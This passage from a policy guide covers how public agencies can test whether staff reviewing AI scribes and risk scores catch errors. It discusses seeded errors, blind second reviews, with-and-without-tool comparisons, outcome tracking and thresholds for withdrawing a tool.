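Airport security already uses seeded errors in live work. Software adds images of fictional threats to X-ray pictures of luggage at unpredictable intervals, then immediately tells the screener whether she found or missed each one. The EDPS suggests that similar tests could keep reviewers of automated decisions alert. The Dutch Data Protection Authority calls this approach "mystery shopping" and proposes giving reviewers misleading data or outputs on purpose. (The authority published final guidelines in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).)

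Such a test carries little risk in luggage screening, because the fictional gun disappears from the screen and the passenger collects her bag. In a care record, a false statement can spread. If a council planted a mention of suicidal thoughts in a real woman's file and the social worker missed it, a hospital might receive the record before anyone removed the statement. A planted fraud flag could stop a real payment. Even if the agency corrected the record the next day, it would have knowingly held false information about someone who had not agreed to take part. Under the EDPS checklist, planted anomalies are acceptable only if the test won't adversely affect individuals or the reviewers' performance.

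Errors planted to test reviewers should go in a separate copy of the system that can't send letters, release money or pass records to another agency. The cases should be fictional, and actors can play the family, which also gives reviewers a recording to check. Real files with the names removed are a weaker choice, because a colleague may recognise an unusual family from its history. One person should keep a list of every planted error and confirm afterwards that none has reached a real record.

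Testing reviewers with fictional cases outside the live queue protects the public but is less realistic, since staff know that no real family is at risk. The agency can partly compensate by using the same screens and deadlines as in ordinary work. It should not add false cases to the live queue to make the test more realistic.

To treat staff fairly, the agency should tell them that it will run such tests, though it need not say which drafts contain errors. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question an algorithm openly. If a missed error leads to a disciplinary meeting, reviewers may reject correct statements to be safe, or stop telling managers about real errors they discovered late. Prompt feedback on what they missed is more useful than discipline, and the agency should publish the team's result without names.

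### A blind second review

A second practitioner can check a random sample of real work. For an AI-written summary, she compares the original draft with its source and lists the serious errors before seeing her colleague's corrections. For a risk score, she reads the information that was available at the time and makes her own decision. The EDPS distinguishes this parallel arrangement from a sequential one, in which the second reviewer knows the first decision and confirms or challenges it. A sequential check is easier to organise, but the first decision can anchor the second reviewer.

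Two independent lists of errors also allow an estimate of how many errors both people missed. If the first reviewers found n₁ errors, the second reviewer found n₂, and m appear on both lists, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first reviewers found 12 serious errors in 200 drafts and the second reviewer found 15, including nine of the same ones. The estimated total is 12 × 15 / 9, or 20. Together they found 18 different errors, so they missed about two. The first reviewers caught nine of the second reviewer's 15, which suggests a catch rate of 60 per cent. This test uses the tool's own mistakes rather than seeded errors.

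The formula assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first reviewer found it. In practice, both will tend to notice a startling fabrication and miss a subtle omission. This increases the overlap between their findings and makes the estimated total too low, so it is best read as a minimum.

A small sample can miss serious errors altogether. The EDPS checklist gives sampling 10 per cent of decision logs as an example. If a council has signed 200 summaries and eight contain a serious error, a random sample of 20 has a 42 per cent chance of including none of the eight, however good the second reviewer is. To get that chance below 5 per cent, the council would have to sample 62 summaries, which would take 62 hours at an hour each.

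Health services sometimes avoid this expense by asking doctors to audit their own notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and rated 356 of the drafts. They looked for hallucinations, bias, accidental omissions and accidental inclusions, and scored from 0 to 5 the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. The harm scale is worth copying because it separates minor errors, such as a wrong date, from dangerous ones, such as a missed allergy. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, providers also audited random notes themselves. This method is weakest for omissions, because a doctor who forgot a patient's remark when she read the draft will probably not remember it during the audit.

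Even a truly independent second review measures agreement rather than accuracy, because two practitioners can make the same mistake. Both might dismiss a sister's reports as spite, as Maya's social worker nearly did. They can also disagree when both positions are reasonable. The EDPS recommends recording how often reviewers agree, which gives the agency a baseline for the results. If two experienced screeners agree in only 75 of 100 cases, the 25 disagreements don't mean that the first screener made 25 errors.

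The sample has to include both refusals and approvals, and enough people from any group for whom the tool may work badly. The check comes after the decision, so someone may already have lost money by the time a reviewer finds the error. Nobody looks at the cases outside the sample. A second review before the decision takes effect would protect people better, but the agency may be able to afford that only for the most serious decisions.

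### Practitioner alone, tool alone and both together

Seeded errors and second reviews measure how well people check the tool, but not whether the agency would do better without it. To measure that, the agency has to compare decisions by practitioners alone, by the tool alone, and by practitioners using the tool. It can take past cases with a known answer and randomly assign practitioners to decide them with or without the tool's output.

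Suppose that in a test of 200 benefit claims, officers alone get 40 wrong and the tool alone gets 30 wrong. If officers using the tool get 22 wrong, the combination is worth keeping because it makes fewer errors than either alone. If they get 34 wrong, the tool has helped them, but they have also overruled it in cases where it was right. If they get 45 wrong, they do worse with the tool, and the agency should have them work without it. The agency could not predict which of these would happen by comparing only officers alone with the tool alone. It should also count wrongly stopped payments separately from overpayments.

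The EDPS lists the belief that people and machines work better together as a common mistake about oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports one comparison in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. The comparison left out notes that clinicians wrote without the tool, so it doesn't settle whether to use the tool.

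Comparing officers' decisions with and without the tool is the test that takes the most staff time. If officers make mistakes in 20 per cent of decisions alone and 15 per cent with the tool, the agency would need about 900 decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At half an hour each, those 1,800 decisions would take 900 staff hours. Having the same officers decide some cases with the tool and some without it can reduce the number, and several councils with the same software could share the work. A small council could not run this test alone, but it could follow the Dutch Data Protection Authority's advice and regularly ask reviewers to decide a case entirely without the algorithm. This would at least show whether they can still do so.

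Welfare agencies have made parts of this comparison. Amsterdam measured Smart Check against its caseworkers, and the two Colorado trials compared screening teams with and without a score. British councils have mostly measured how much time their AI scribes save.

Using past cases can also make the tool look better than it is, because practitioners can't gather their own information. This was true of the social workers whom researchers compared with ChatGPT. Many child protection decisions have no agreed right answer to mark against. The test is better suited to benefit claims, which can be checked against payslips, and to summaries, which can be checked against a recording.

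### Following cases after the decision

An agency can also count later outcomes, such as appeals that succeed, debts it has to cancel, and children who reach hospital with injuries soon after a report about them was closed. The Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends tracking complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. Much of this information already exists, so most of the work is linking records and getting legal permission to do so. The results can take years, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

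The success rate of appeals doesn't show how many decisions were wrong, because it leaves out people who didn't appeal. Suppose officers stop 200 payments, 20 claimants appeal and 12 win. Sixty per cent of the appeals succeeded, but even if every appeal result is correct, the number of wrong decisions could be anywhere from 12 to 192. The 180 people who did not appeal may have accepted a correct decision, or they may have been too ill or frightened to challenge a wrong one.

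The gap is larger when a hotline screens out a report. If it receives 1,000 reports and investigates 450, it learns something about those 450 families but rarely finds out what happened to the children in the other 550. Another report may arrive, but only if someone notices a problem and calls, so a family that few professionals see can look safe. The *Better Together* trial reduced this problem by using hospital records, though these cover only harm that leads to a hospital visit.

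Investigating a random selection of the screened-out families would fill the gap, but would also send officials into homes where nobody had found a reason to go. A less intrusive method is to have a second screener read 50 closed reports a month and phone the people who made them. At 20 minutes per report, this would take about 17 hours a month. It would uncover some mistakes and give those children a second chance of help, but it could not establish how many of the 550 were safe.

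Outcomes alone are not enough to judge whether a reviewer did her job. A careful screener may close a report on good evidence, and the child may come to harm six months later when a new partner moves in. Another may sign off without reading the report, and the child may be fine. An investigation may also have prevented the harm that the score predicted. Follow-up is more useful for finding patterns across hundreds of cases, such as one office losing twice as many appeals as its neighbour, than for judging one decision.

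### What the results should trigger

The agency should decide how it will respond to a bad result before it gets one. Managers who have just paid for a tool will otherwise be tempted to explain the result away. In its guidance page *Human review*, the ICO asks organisations to write down the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance, and to report results to senior management. It doesn't specify the numbers, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how effective review must be.

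Different failures need different remedies.

| What the tests find | Response |
|---|---|
| A few reviewers miss far more than the rest, and a longer test confirms it | Retrain them and recheck their recent work |
| Most reviewers miss more errors on busy days or late in a shift | Give them more time or fewer cases, then test again |
| Reviewers cope well except with one kind of case | Stop using the tool for that kind of case |
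| Reviewers still miss too many serious errors after training and extra time | Withdraw the tool |
| Practitioners do better without the tool | Withdraw it, even if they catch most of its errors |

Some AI scribes may be best used only for certain kinds of meeting. In the GP survey, 38 per cent of users said that scribes made more errors when several patients or carers were in the room. A council with the same problem could keep the scribe for meetings with one person and have social workers take their own notes at family conferences.

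A council could decide that no more than one in 100 signed care assessments may contain a serious error. If 10 per cent of drafts contain one, reviewers may miss no more than 10 per cent of them. Finding all 30 seeded errors would just satisfy this, because the upper limit on the miss rate is then 9.5 per cent. If reviewers found 29, the upper limit would rise to 14.9 per cent, and the test would be too small to show whether they meet the standard. The council could then plant more errors and require a full check of every serious record until it had the answer. If reviewers found only 18, the council could act without further testing, because they would clearly be missing too many.

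An error tolerance also has to take account of how often errors occur without the tool. If 4 per cent of checked AI summaries contain a serious error, compared with 8 per cent of summaries social workers write themselves, withdrawing the tool for missing a 1 per cent target would make the records worse. It would be better to reduce errors in both kinds of summary.

Some results should lead a council to stop using a tool immediately rather than wait for the next quarterly test, for example if two reviewers have signed a record in which an AI scribe invented an allegation of abuse. The EDPS wants reviewers to have the authority to halt the whole system when they suspect a systematic fault, without risk of reprisal. It also says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be used until its developers have dealt with the risks. The researcher writing in The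 Parliament Magazine would require randomised trials of human oversight as part of the approval process, and would keep a system out of use if reviewers could not prevent its biases.

An agency can stop using an AI tool more easily if it has kept another way to work. The ICO suggests agreeing on a fallback, and how long it will last, for when developers are fixing a fault, and returning to manual review if performance drops below the tolerance. A council should try a week without its AI scribe before relying on it to cut typing staff and raise caseloads, because after those changes it may not be able to do without the tool for even that long.

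An update to the tool should also trigger a new test, because reviewers may have learned to look for errors that the new version no longer makes. Withdrawing the tool doesn't correct the records that people have already signed. If eight faulty summaries a month were filed from January to June, 48 are still on file when the council switches the tool off in July. If the labels on AI-drafted text also record the tool's version, the council can find those summaries and start by rechecking the ones that still affect someone's care.
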